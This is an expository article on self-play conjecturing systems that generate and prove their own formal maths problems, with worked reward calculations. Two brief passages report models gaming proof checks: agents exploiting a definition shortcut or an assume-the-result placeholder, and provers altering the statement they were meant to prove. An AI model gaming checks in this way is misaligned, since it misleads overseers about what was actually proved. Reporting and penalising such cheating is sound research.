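# Self-play conjecturing systems that generate and prove their own mathematical problems

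## What self-play conjecturing systems are

A self-play conjecturing system is an AI system that generates mathematical statements, tries to prove them, and trains on the results. The part that generates statements is called the conjecturer, and the part that attempts proofs is called the prover. A single language model can fill both roles, or two models can divide them. Each generated statement is a conjecture until the system proves it, and it may be false. Because the system produces its own practice problems, its training can continue after people run out of problems to supply. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that in principle nothing bounds what such a system can learn, but that in practice existing systems have reached plateaus.

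### Proof assistants

Training of this kind depends on automatic checking. A formal statement is a mathematical claim written in a language with exact rules, much like a programming language, so software can process it unambiguously. In Lean, one such language, `theorem two_add_one : 2 + 1 = 3` is a formal statement. Adding `:= rfl` proves it by having Lean compute both sides and confirm that they agree. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formal proof against axioms and earlier results, as *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) explains. Lean is also a proof assistant, and it displays "No goals" when nothing remains to prove. Isabelle is another commonly used proof assistant.

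If the proof assistant accepts a proof, nobody has to trust the prover's reasoning. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that Lean checks whether a formal statement follows from its assumptions and cannot detect whether the statement means what its writer intended. The survey gives cases in which models exploited this gap. In one, a group of cooperating AI agents used a shortcut in a definition to pass 34 of 71 Lean tasks. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result.

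Lean's acceptance of a proof does not measure its quality either. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared AI-written proofs from OpenAI with those in mathlib, Lean's main library. Forty percent of the OpenAI proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of the mathlib proofs. Lean accepts valid proofs even when they are padded or their theorems are dull, so a system that chooses its own theorems needs another way to judge which ones are worth proving.

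### Expert iteration and sparse reward

A language model is a neural network that generates text piece by piece. Since a formal proof is text, a language model can serve as a prover that takes a formal statement and outputs a candidate proof. Some provers write the whole proof at once, while others propose one step at a time and receive the proof assistant's response before proposing the next. Generation is partly random, so repeated attempts at the same statement can differ. A prover's pass rate on a statement is the share of independent attempts that the proof assistant accepts.

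The standard way to improve a prover without human-written proofs is expert iteration. Researchers fix a set of statements, sample proofs for them, keep the proofs the proof assistant accepts, train the prover on those, and repeat. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) ran eight rounds of this procedure on about 25,000 statements from mathlib. The share of held-out mathlib theorems the prover proved in a single attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%.

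Once the easy statements are used up, the prover gets few new proofs to train on, because most of its attempts at the remaining statements fail. If the pass rate on a statement is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 and 32 attempts per round, that chance is about 0.3%, so the prover would typically need about 300 rounds to find one proof. Researchers call this scarcity of successful attempts sparse reward.

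In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) measured how rare correct proofs become. They used an Isabelle translation of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 formal versions of informal problems. When their system had proved about 11.4% of the collection, they sampled 2.5 million proofs for the remaining statements, and only 131 were correct, or roughly one in 19,000. Some of the remaining statements could not be proved at all. When Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved statements from the Lean version by hand, they judged 13 unprovable, often because the original problem had left out an assumption. More computing power does not help with such statements, and it helps only slowly with those that are true but hard to prove.

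Polu and colleagues had already proposed to remedy this by adding easier statements of varied difficulty, so that proving some would prepare the prover for others. They produced some by hand and others with a program that generated inequalities. They thought the key role of self-play in games is to provide a curriculum without supervision, and that continuous improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to generating suitable statements. In self-play conjecturing, a model generates those statements.

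### One turn of the loop

A toy version of arithmetic shows the whole cycle. Let the only basic symbols be 0 and a successor function *s*, so that 1 is *s*(0), 2 is *s*(*s*(0)) and 3 is *s*(*s*(*s*(0))). Two axioms define addition: *n* + 0 = *n*, and *n* + *s*(*m*) = *s*(*n* + *m*). Suppose the conjecturer, early in training, generates two grammatical conjectures, 2 + 1 = 0 and 2 + 1 = 3. The prover makes eight attempts at each, and the proof assistant checks all sixteen.

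Every attempt at 2 + 1 = 0 fails, because the statement is false. Suppose two of the eight attempts at 2 + 1 = 3 succeed. They rewrite 2 + 1 as 2 + *s*(0), apply the second axiom to get *s*(2 + 0), and apply the first to get *s*(2), which is 3. The pass rates are 0 and 1/4.

The training procedure then gives the conjecturer a curriculum reward, which is any reward based on how suitable its conjecture is as practice for the prover. The most common kind is a difficulty reward, which depends on how hard the conjecture is for the current prover. It is typically zero for a pass rate of zero, small or zero for a high pass rate, and largest for a pass rate that is low but positive. Under such a rule, 2 + 1 = 0 gets no reward and 2 + 1 = 3 gets a large one.

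The prover then trains on its two accepted proofs, and the conjecturer trains to generate statements like 2 + 1 = 3 more often. After a few rounds, the prover proves 2 + 1 = 3 every time, so the conjecturer no longer earns a reward for it. It now earns a reward for something harder, perhaps the claim that 0 + *n* = *n* for every *n*, which needs a proof by induction. Nobody has to set a schedule of difficulty, because the same scoring rule rewards different statements as the prover changes.

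A score of zero in this scheme does not distinguish a false conjecture from a true one that the prover cannot yet prove. The early prover would probably have failed on the true statement 0 + *n* = *n* as well as on the false 2 + 1 = 0. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024), the source of both equations, describes a way to learn from such failures. The system often generates conjectures like 2 + 1 = 0, and while searching unsuccessfully for a proof, it derives other statements that are true, which may include 2 + 1 = 3. It then stores the derivation as a successful proof of the true statement and trains both the conjecturing and proving roles on it. This mattered a great deal in the experiments because the prover proved only about 10 to 20% of the conjectures in each initial batch.

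### Why mathematics differs from Go

The term self-play comes from games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became stronger than any human player. Poesia and colleagues largely accept an analogy between mathematics and such games, with axioms as the rules and proofs as the moves. A proof assistant can check whether a proof succeeds, just as the rules of Go determine who has won. But Go has a fixed starting position, while the axioms don't determine which statement to prove, so mathematicians have to choose one themselves. Poesia and colleagues call mathematics a game with intrinsic rewards, meaning that the players set their own goals.

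Theorem proving also lacks a natural opponent. A Go program that plays a copy of itself always meets a player of its own strength, whereas a prover faces statements whose difficulty does not adjust to its ability. The conjecturer takes the opponent's role, though it differs from an ordinary opponent. *GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calls its training adversarial, since the model that writes problems receives more reward when the prover succeeds less often. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes the two roles as cooperative. GAR's reward rule fits the cooperative description better, because the problem writer receives no reward for a problem that the prover never solves. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a problem would be the writer's best move.

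Because of this difference, a program that keeps beating its former self at Go is getting better at Go, barring odd blind spots, but a prover that keeps proving its own system's conjectures may be getting better at problems that have little to do with any mathematics people care about. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) make this point about self-generated exercises in general, observing that a model could generate trillions of correct addition problems, but training on them would be useless outside arithmetic.

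### Ancestry

Programs that pose their own mathematical questions date back about fifty years. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, described the Automated Mathematician, which began with 115 elementary concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for extending them. It arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and it conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way. It judged ideas by its rules and by numerical evidence, and was not designed to prove them. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that its seeming promise "was not borne out". The idea of training one agent on tasks set by another came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) had an agent named Alice carry out a sequence of actions that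 a second agent, Bob, then had to undo or repeat. Alice's reward grew with the time Bob took and shrank with the time Alice took, which favoured the simplest tasks that Bob could not yet do. Alice set each task by performing it, so the task was nearly always possible, whereas a system that poses conjectures has no such assurance that they can be proved.

*Designing Game of Theorems* (Nagashima, 2019) applied the idea to proofs. Two provers that compete on a fixed set of known theorems will stop improving once they can prove them all, even if they are still far from proving an open problem such as Goldbach's conjecture. Nagashima therefore proposed treating conjecturing and proof search as one problem. Each prover would work on the open problem, collect the smaller statements it proved along the way, and give them to its rival to prove. This was an early design with no experiments. Haluptzok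 and colleagues ran experiments using programming puzzles instead of theorems. A language model wrote puzzles as Python functions, then searched for inputs that made each function return "true", and a Python interpreter checked the answers. Training on the correct puzzle-solution pairs more than doubled the models' accuracy on human-written puzzles. The method used no curriculum reward. The researchers asked for puzzles similar to the human examples because they thought hard puzzles of a very different kind might not help.

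### The main systems

- Minimo (June 2024), by Poesia and colleagues, starts from the axioms of a small domain, such as arithmetic or group theory, with an untrained model and no human theorems.
- STP, the Self-play Theorem Prover (February 2025), by Dong and Ma, starts from a pretrained language model and generates variations on seed theorems, which are known statements that the conjecturer receives as starting points.
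- *LeanConjecturer* (2025), from June of that year, is a relative that generates conjectures in Lean as material for provers.
- *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), from September, describes a relative that includes theorems in the prover's input, where later proofs can use them as lemmas.
- GAR (October 2025), by Wang and colleagues, fuses two existing problems into a harder one, translates it into Lean, and trains the fusing model alongside the prover.
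- AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, present, trains on millions of machine-translated problems and, for the hardest ones, also on millions of generated variants.
- SGS, or Self-Guided Self-Play (April 2026), by Bailey and colleagues, aims its conjectures at unsolved target problems, the statements that people want proved, and adds a third role that grades each conjecture's relevance and clarity.

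### Outcome-directed choice

All of these systems generate targets for a prover, which can look like planning from outside. An outcome-directed, or consequentialist, choice is one made because of a prediction about what it will bring about. Suppose two piano students pick the same study on Monday. The first follows her teacher's rule to practise whatever she got right about a quarter of the time last week. The second hopes to perform a certain sonata in June and expects the study to strengthen her left hand, which the sonata requires. An observer couldn't tell these reasons apart from Monday's choice alone. But if the concert programme changes to a piece that doesn't require that strength, the second student has a reason to pick another study, while the first carries on as before. The teacher may well have had a future concert in mind when she made the rule, but the student can follow it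 without thinking of one.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) draw on a related definition from psychology in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that set their own goals. A goal is "a cognitive representation of a future object" that an organism is committed to approach or avoid, and behaviour that follows from one is proactive rather than reactive. For machine learning, they reduce this to a representation of the goal and a function that measures progress toward it. A prover working on a conjecture has both, since the formal statement represents the goal and the proof assistant's verdict measures progress. This does little to show whether the conjecturer has a goal too, because it might select a statement for what its proof will make possible later, or might simply generate the kind of statement that earned reward before.

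A simple rule and a forecast can lead to the same conjecture, so it is unclear what a system's choice of targets shows about outcome-directed thinking. A conjecturer is myopic if training optimises it only for the current round's reward and gives no credit for effects on later rounds. Its conjectures may still make the prover stronger in those rounds. It is therefore also unclear under what conditions a reward for difficulty, or for learning progress (the measured change in the prover's ability after training), amounts to valuing future capability.

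## How a system produces a conjecture

How much a system's conjectures reveal about it depends on how much freedom it had in generating them. In every system so far, people partly determine the subject in advance by supplying axioms, seed theorems, source problems or definitions. The systems also need a way to handle output that is not a mathematical statement.

### Minimo: starting from the axioms

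Minimo's conjecturer is a small neural network that starts with random weights and writes one character at a time. On its own it would produce gibberish, so Poesia and colleagues use constrained decoding. At each step, a program computes which continuations could still lead to a valid statement, and the network chooses only from those.

In Minimo's formal language, every expression has a type, such as "number" or "proposition", and every symbol has a rule for the types it takes and the type it gives. The symbol + takes two numbers and gives a number, and = takes two numbers and gives a proposition. A statement is a finished expression of type proposition. The program tracks the type of the next gap and allows only symbols that can fill it.

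Suppose the vocabulary consists of 0, the successor function *s*, +, = and the phrase "for every *n*". The table shows how the model could build the claim that 0 + *n* = *n* for every *n*. Each symbol comes before the things it applies to, so 0 + *n* becomes + 0 *n*. The table treats each symbol as one token, the unit of text a model writes in one step, but Minimo's model writes one character at a time, so a longer name takes it several steps.

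| Gap to fill | Legal symbols | Choice | Text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| proposition | for every, = | for every *n* | for every *n*: |
| proposition | for every, = | = | for every *n*: = |
| number, left of = | 0, *s*, +, *n* | + | for every *n*: = + |
| number, first in the sum | 0, *s*, +, *n* | 0 | for every *n*: = + 0 |
| number, second in the sum | 0, *s*, +, *n* | *n* | for every *n*: = + 0 *n* |
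| number, right of = | 0, *s*, +, *n* | *n* | for every *n*: = + 0 *n* *n* |

The statement is complete after six choices because no gaps remain. The variable *n* became legal only after the first choice introduced it. If the model picked evenly among the legal symbols, it would write this statement with probability (1/2)² × (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 1,024. If it had picked 0 in the last row, it would have written 0 + *n* = 0, which is just as well formed but is false for every *n* except 0. The types guarantee that a statement is meaningful, but the prover has to determine whether it is true.

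A sample can still be too long. Before any variable exists, the legal symbols for a number are 0, *s* and +, which open zero, one and two new gaps respectively. A model that picks evenly among them opens, on average, one new gap for every gap it fills, so some expressions become very long before all their gaps are filled. Poesia and colleagues cap a conjecture at 150 tokens, and the system rejects fewer than 10% of its samples. Training later changes the probabilities of the legal symbols, but the same constraint keeps the conjectures well formed throughout.

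People choose only the axioms and the basic symbols, but even this choice favours some subjects. In arithmetic, a claim about sums takes a few symbols, while a claim about primes must include the definition of a prime every time. Minimo works with a fixed library, so it cannot define "prime" once and reuse the definition.

### STP: variations on a seed theorem

STP's conjecturer is a language model that was pretrained on a large body of text, including mathematics, before self-play began. Dong and Ma place no grammatical constraint on what it writes. They give it a prompt, the text from which a model continues, containing a seed theorem, a proof of that theorem, and a lemma, meaning any earlier result that the proof uses. Labels in the prompt mark the seed as an easy theorem and indicate that the model should write a hard one.

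In one of their examples, the lemma is that squares are never negative. The seed theorem concerns three non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and says that *a*² + *b*² + *c*² ≤ 1/4 + *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³. The conjecturer keeps the three variables and their sum, makes the numbers strictly positive, and writes

*a*³/(*ab*) + *b*³/(*bc*) + *c*³/(*ca*) ≥ 1 − *a*² − *b*² − *c*².

This conjecture is true because the left side simplifies to *a*²/*b* + *b*²/*c* + *c*²/*a*, which is at least 1 whenever the three numbers add up to 1, and the right side is always less than 1.

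Before self-play starts, the model learns the format for conjectures from human-written libraries. Each library file usually covers one self-contained subject, like a textbook chapter. Dong and Ma search each file for a lemma followed by two theorems, X and then Y, whose proofs both use the lemma. They train the model to write Y when given the lemma, X and the proof of X. For example, if a file proves that a number dividing both *b* and *c* also divides *b* + *c*, and then uses this fact to prove two theorems, the model practises writing the second theorem after reading the first. The theorems it initially proposes therefore follow patterns in how people ordered their libraries.

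During self-play, the seeds are statements from the existing problem collection, mainly LeanWorkbook, that the system has already proved. The program uses the proof assistant to identify the lemmas in each proof and creates a separate prompt for each lemma. Half the time, it also adds a prompt whose lemma is the trivial statement "True", which lets the model write a conjecture without a particular direction. In one such case, the model produced a conjecture about three positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with sum 1. Half of the conjecture was that three copies of 1/(*a* + *b* + *c*)² add up to at least 3/4, which reduces to 3 ≥ 3/4 because each copy equals 1.

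Without a limit, a few common lemmas would dominate the prompts. Proofs of inequalities, for example, often use the fact that squares are non-negative. Dong and Ma allow each lemma in at most 0.1*n* prompts, where *n* is the number of statement-proof pairs used to build the prompts. With 20,000 pairs, the fact about squares could appear in at most 2,000 prompts, even if 15,000 of the proofs used it. The program also removes duplicate combinations of seed and lemma.

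The model can write malformed statements, but they never enter the training data because Lean cannot accept a proof of a statement it cannot parse. In the Isabelle experiments, Dong and Ma also counted a conjecture as invalid if one of Isabelle's search tools found it equivalent to the seed. They then randomly select at most as many conjectures as there are unproved problems in the collection, which divides the prover's attempts equally between conjectures and existing problems. The Lean run produced 3.6 million conjectures in 48 rounds, or about 75,000 per round.

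People determine much more of the subject matter here than in Minimo. They wrote the seed problems, many of which are inequalities, and most of the lemmas. A conjecture earns a reward only if its proof uses the lemma in the prompt. The conjecturer decides which variation to write. SGS starts from unsolved problems instead.

### GAR: two problems fused into one

GAR first writes its problems in ordinary language. It draws on 793,243 problems written in words from LeanWorkbook and NuminaMath, another large problem collection. A program picks two at random, and the conjecturer, which Wang and colleagues call the statement fuser, combines them. It is told to identify the knowledge each problem needs, then write a single solvable problem that takes several steps and uses at least two key components of each original. A second model translates the result into Lean, which is called autoformalisation,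 and Lean filters out translations with grammatical errors.

For example, fusion could combine the problem of proving that the product of two consecutive integers is even with the problem of proving that one of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 3. A fused problem could be to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every integer *n*. The solver has to factor *n*³ − *n* as (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1) and then use both original facts.

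Wang and colleagues separate fusion from translation for two reasons. First, earlier work had found that a prover does better on a formal problem when it also has the problem in words, which a fuser that writes in words provides. Second, they found that general language models of the size they used, about 8 billion parameters, have a limited grasp of formal languages. Such a model would miss important relations between two Lean statements, and much of what it wrote would fail to compile, a weakness they also see in STP. Even when the model worked in words, its usual long reasoning before an answer made the problems worse, so they skipped that stage and had it begin with a more focused analysis.

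The drawback of this separation is that a translation can compile and still be wrong. If the translator made *n* a real number in the example above, the statement would still compile in Lean, but it would be almost trivial to prove, since every real number is 6 times some real number.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether two source problems are better than one. They replaced fusion with a method that rewrites a single problem into a more advanced one, and trained the same prover on the results. They tested the prover on miniF2F, a benchmark of 244 formal problems mostly at the level of school competitions, with 32 attempts at each. It solved 77.87% before training, 75.41% after training on rewritten single problems, and 80.33% after training with GAR. They suggest that their fuser could not make a problem hard enough from one example. The evidence is thin because each change from the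 starting score amounts to six problems.

GAR picks the two problems at random, so the fuser can learn how to combine a pair but not which problems to choose. The pool contains about 315 billion possible pairs, far more than GAR's main runs used (1,024 per round for three or five rounds).

### Conjecturers without training

A strong general-purpose model can also write conjectures with no training for the task. *LeanConjecturer* describes a pipeline that gives OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, a whole file from mathlib and instructions to write as many new theorems as possible, each with "slight variations" on one in the file. Models that write complete Lean files often import libraries or use lemmas that do not exist, so o3 writes only the statements. A program then adds the standard imports and copies the surrounding declarations from the mathlib file.

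Lean then checks whether each statement is valid, whether it is new, and whether aesop, a general tool for automatic proof, fails to prove it. To test novelty, the pipeline runs a command that searches for an existing theorem that settles the statement at once. From 40 mathlib files, the model wrote 12,289 conjectures, of which 10,950 were valid. Only 4,130 of the valid ones were new, and aesop failed to prove 3,776 of those. Repetition was a much bigger problem than invalid statements, since the novelty check removed 62% of the valid conjectures.

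The valid and new conjectures become the input for another round, up to a limit of 15 rounds. For 25 of the 40 files, the model was still producing new statements when it reached the limit. For a mathlib file with a single theorem, the model wrote one invalid conjecture when the prompt left out the phrase "as many as possible". With the phrase, it wrote 412 conjectures, including 108 valid ones that aesop could not prove.

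None of these checks establishes that a conjecture is true. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, made 128 attempts at each of a separate set of 192 topology conjectures and proved only 47. The other 145 were either false or too hard for the model, and nobody determined which were false.

*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* describes the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, which adds a prover and a memory. The memory is a library, a Lean file that begins with the user's definitions. One copy of o3 reads the library and writes conjectures. It is explicitly allowed to write false ones, and Lean discards those that are malformed or already known. Another copy gets up to 16 attempts to prove each remaining conjecture and sees Lean's error messages after each failure. Each proved conjecture joins the library with its proof, and both copies read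 the longer file in the next round. The model's weights never change, so any improvement comes from the text in its context.

In the experiment, the library started with definitions of three lesser-known properties of sets in topology, named P1, P2 and P3 so that o3 could not rely on anything it had read about them. The researchers checked whether the system would find one known theorem, that if two sets have property P2, so does their overlap. The loop found it in 5 of 20 runs. A simpler method, in which the model wrote each statement together with its proof, never found it in 20 runs, although it produced an average of 328 theorems per run, compared with the loop's 106. If both methods had been equally likely to find the theorem, there would have been about a 2.4% chance that all five successes came from the loop.

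Writing the statement first and then making several attempts at a proof helps because it raises the share of hard theorems among those the system proves. Suppose the model writes a certain statement with probability *s* and its pass rate on that statement is *p*. If the model writes statement and proof together, the theorem appears at a rate proportional to *sp*. If it fixes the statement and then makes up to *K* attempts, the rate is proportional to *s*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*). Take two statements that the model is equally likely to write, with pass rates of 50% and 1%. Under the first method, the easy theorem appears 50 times as often as the hard one. With 16 attempts per statement, the system proves the easy one almost always and the hard one about 15% of the time, so the ratio falls to about 7. The formula treats attempts as independent, although the real prover sees its earlier errors.

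The growing library helped too. The researchers gave o3 the libraries from the five successful runs, as they stood before the theorem appeared, and it proved the theorem again in 7 of 80 tries. With only the definitions, it failed in all 80. The published example of a proof cites no other theorem from the library, which suggests that the earlier proofs served as models of technique. When the researchers asked o3 in English to prove the theorem, it answered all 16 times that the theorem was false. The loop still reached the theorem because its conjecturer could write a statement without first judging it true.

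The conjectures still depended heavily on people's choices. The researchers picked three definitions that mathematicians had already found worth studying, and they acknowledge that the resulting theorems were fairly natural to conjecture.

### Which statements each method can reach

Minimo can in principle generate any statement that its symbols can express within 150 tokens, but most of these statements are of little interest. The grammar that produces *n* + 0 = *n* also produces (*n* + 0) + 0 = *n* and ((*n* + 0) + 0) + 0 = *n*, which take longer to prove but involve no new idea. Chen and Li report this kind of problem in Minimo, whose conjectures became longer and more complicated instead of deeper.

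The systems built on pretrained models write in Lean or Isabelle, which can express far more mathematics than Minimo's small domains. Their inputs, rather than a rule of grammar, keep them near familiar problems. STP and GAR draw every seed from the original collections that people supplied, so even after dozens of rounds, each conjecture is one step away from something in those collections, though training can change what kind of step the conjecturer takes. The pipeline in *LeanConjecturer* can move up to 15 steps from a mathlib file, because each round starts from the previous round's output, and the Conjecturing-Proving Loop can keep moving until it reaches its computing limit.

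The same output can be stronger evidence about the conjecturer in one system than in another. If STP writes an inequality in three variables, the seed and the lemma in its prompt may explain most of that choice. Minimo has no seed, so any regularity in its conjectures must come from the axioms, the grammar and the rewards it has received.

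## How difficulty is measured and rewarded

All of these systems use the prover to measure how hard a conjecture is. Minimo computes how probable the steps of a finished proof were, while STP, GAR and SGS make several separate attempts and count the successes. Each system then uses its own rule to turn that measurement into training for the conjecturer.

### Minimo: how probable the proof was

Minimo's prover builds a proof one step at a time. At each point a program lists the legal steps, and the model gives each one a probability. The likelihood of a finished proof is the product of its steps' probabilities. If a proof has three steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10, its likelihood is 1/100. Poesia and colleagues measure a conjecture's difficulty by the logarithm of this number, the log-likelihood, which is about −4.6 here and is lower for harder conjectures.

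The prover searches through many combinations of steps to find a proof, so the length of the search could also measure difficulty. Poesia and colleagues found that less likely proofs generally took longer to find. The log-likelihood takes less computation, because the system can score statements it proved by accident during failed searches without running a new search for each.

After each batch, the system ranks the proofs by likelihood and labels the statements with the least likely 10% of proofs "hard", those with the most likely 50% "trivial", and the remaining 40% "easy". The conjecturer trains on the labeled statements, so it learns what each kind looks like. In the next round, the system prompts it for hard ones. The system uses these labels instead of a numerical reward.

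These labels are relative to the batch, so one proof in ten counts as hard even if all of them were easy for the prover. Batches can become easy, as when Poesia and colleagues switched off learning from failed searches and every conjecture the prover could still prove ended up with a high log-likelihood.

A log-likelihood also describes only one proof, while a statement may have many. Suppose a statement has 100 proofs and the prover finds each with probability 0.5%. Half of its attempts would succeed, yet each proof would have a log-likelihood of −5.3, lower than that of the three-step proof above. The statement would look hard by Minimo's measure but fairly easy by its pass rate.

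### STP, GAR and SGS: how often the prover succeeds

In STP, the prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. Dong and Ma train the conjecturer only on conjectures that the prover proves in one to eight of these attempts, a pass rate of at most 1/4. The rule does not favour harder conjectures within this range, although a later elegance filter and a reweighting step change the selection for other reasons. The conjecturer then trains to generate the selected conjectures from their seeds.

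GAR makes 16 attempts and computes a number for each conjecture. If *p* is the pass rate, Wang and colleagues set the reward to

(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*) if *p* is above 0, and 0 if *p* is 0.

Here *m* is the share of proofs in which the prover altered the statement it was supposed to prove, so the second factor penalizes this kind of cheating. The system then subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. Training makes the conjecturer more likely to write conjectures whose resulting score is above zero and less likely to write those whose score is below zero.

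SGS tries to prove each conjecture eight times, and the fraction of attempts that succeed is the pass rate, *p*. The difficulty reward is zero if no attempt succeeds or if *p* is among the highest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 − *p*, which is at most 7/8. Bailey and colleagues multiply this reward by a score from a judge. They note that most earlier self-play methods for language models used the pass rate alone.

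A separate, wider filter selects the prover's training data. STP trains the prover on proofs of statements with a pass rate below 1/2, and GAR and SGS also exclude statements that the prover proves more than half the time. STP therefore trains the prover on proofs of a conjecture with a 40% pass rate, but does not train the conjecturer to generate similar conjectures.

### Four conjectures under each rule

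Suppose the prover makes 32 attempts at each of four conjectures. It proves A 30 times, B 16 times, C 4 times and D never. The table applies each rule to these results. Its last row adds *p*(1 − *p*), a score that other researchers use to choose among existing problems.

| Rule | A (30 of 32) | B (16 of 32) | C (4 of 32) | D (0 of 32) | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate *p* | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 | |
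| Minimo's label | trivial | easy | hard | none | C |
| STP's selection | no | no | yes | no | C |
| GAR's reward | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | C |
| SGS's difficulty reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | C |
| *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 | B |

The GAR row assumes that the prover never altered a statement. The SGS row assumes that A is among the easiest 30% of the batch and B is not. The Minimo row assumes that each provable conjecture has only one proof, so the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the pass rate, which is −0.06 for A, −0.69 for B and −2.08 for C. It also assumes that half the proofs in the batch score above −0.5 and a tenth score below −2. In a later batch where a tenth of the proofs score below −3, C would only be "easy".

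Changing *m* can change which problem GAR rewards most. If the prover altered the statement in half of its proofs for C, the reward for C would fall from 0.88 to 0.44, and B would have the highest reward, at 0.50.

If these four conjectures were GAR's whole batch, the average reward would be 0.36, and the rewards after GAR's batch adjustment would be about −0.8 for A, 0.4 for B, 1.5 for C and −1.0 for D. Training would then make the conjecturer less likely to write A or D, even though A's reward was positive before the adjustment. STP leaves A and D out of the training data, so it does not directly discourage either.

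The rules that treat C alike would treat other conjectures differently. If the prover proves one conjecture in 1 of 32 attempts and another in 8 of 32, STP selects both. GAR gives the first a higher reward, 0.97 against 0.75. Under *p*(1 − *p*), the second scores about six times as much as the first, 0.19 against 0.03.

### The case for one half

If a prover solves a problem with probability *p*, the score *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when the prover always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 1/4 when *p* is one half. The score is the variance of the outcome if a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) call this score learnability and give a mathematical reason to prefer problems that score highly.

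Their argument concerns a common family of reinforcement learning methods that compare each attempt with the average attempt at the same problem. Training makes better-than-average attempts more likely and worse ones less likely. For B, the average is 0.5, so each success counts +0.5 and each failure −0.5. The model learns nothing from D, where every attempt equals the average of 0, or from a problem it solves every time. The average of the squared differences is *p*(1 − *p*). Foster and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the improvement from one small training step cannot exceed a quantity proportional to this score.

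They tested the idea on language models that solve ordinary maths problems from fixed collections. At each training step, the model attempted every problem in a pool eight times, and they trained it on the problems with the highest scores. The pool was usually four times as large as the training batch. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, this raised one model's final test accuracy from 22.8% to 24.9%. The method matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in about a third as many steps.

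The result does not show that one half is the right target for every system. It sets an upper limit on improvement, and a system can still improve little by training on a problem with a high limit. Foster and colleagues found that training on highly learnable problems did not always improve performance, partly because gains on the training problems carried over poorly to new ones.

The limit also depends on the training method. Some methods, including the one GAR uses to train its prover, divide each difference by the standard deviation for the problem. Foster and colleagues show that this removes the link between the score and the expected size of the training step. STP trains its prover only on accepted proofs, without comparing them with failed attempts, so the argument does not directly apply to it either. A lower target may make sense for a prover that learns only from its successes,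 because a proof it rarely finds is more likely to contain something it has not yet learned.

### Estimating a pass rate from a few attempts

The systems all estimate a conjecture's true pass rate from 8, 16 or 32 attempts, and the estimate is poor for hard conjectures. If the true pass rate is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.99³², or 27.5%. With 16 attempts it is about 15%, and with 8 it is about 8%.

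If 1,000 conjectures all had a true pass rate of 1%, a prover making 32 attempts at each would prove about 275 of them at least once. STP would put those 275 in its band and leave out the other 725, although all 1,000 are equally hard. It would also overestimate the pass rates of the 275, since the lowest nonzero rate that 32 attempts can produce is 1/32, or about 3%. With eight attempts, the lowest is 12.5%.

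Bad luck also affects conjectures of more suitable difficulty. If a conjecture had a true pass rate of 20%, the solver would fail all eight attempts about 17% of the time, and the conjecture would earn nothing from SGS. With 32 attempts, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

This noise changes which difficulty earns the highest reward on average. A conjecturer that aims for very low pass rates will usually get zero, even though 1 − *p* is largest for the hardest conjecture that the prover can still prove. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analyse this in a system where one model plants bugs in software and then tries to repair them. Their reward also rises as fewer repairs succeed and drops sharply if they all fail. They find that with eight attempts, the expected reward peaks at a true success rate of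 around 0.2.

A short calculation gives the peak for the plain 1 − *p* rule. With *K* attempts, the expected reward is

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

The first term is the average of 1 − *p* over all possible results. The second removes the cases in which every attempt fails, which would otherwise receive the full reward of 1. This expression is largest at a true pass rate of about 26% for 8 attempts, 17% for 16 and 11% for 32. With eight attempts, the average reward is 0.65 for a conjecture with a 26% pass rate and 0.07 for one with a 1% pass rate. In practice, the rule therefore favours moderately hard conjectures over the hardest provable ones, and the number of attempts partly determines how hard.

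More attempts per conjecture would reduce the noise but require more compute. If a conjecture has a pass rate of 1%, a system needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of proving it at least once. Making that many attempts at each of the roughly 75,000 conjectures in one round of STP would bring the total to more than 22 million, up from 2.4 million.

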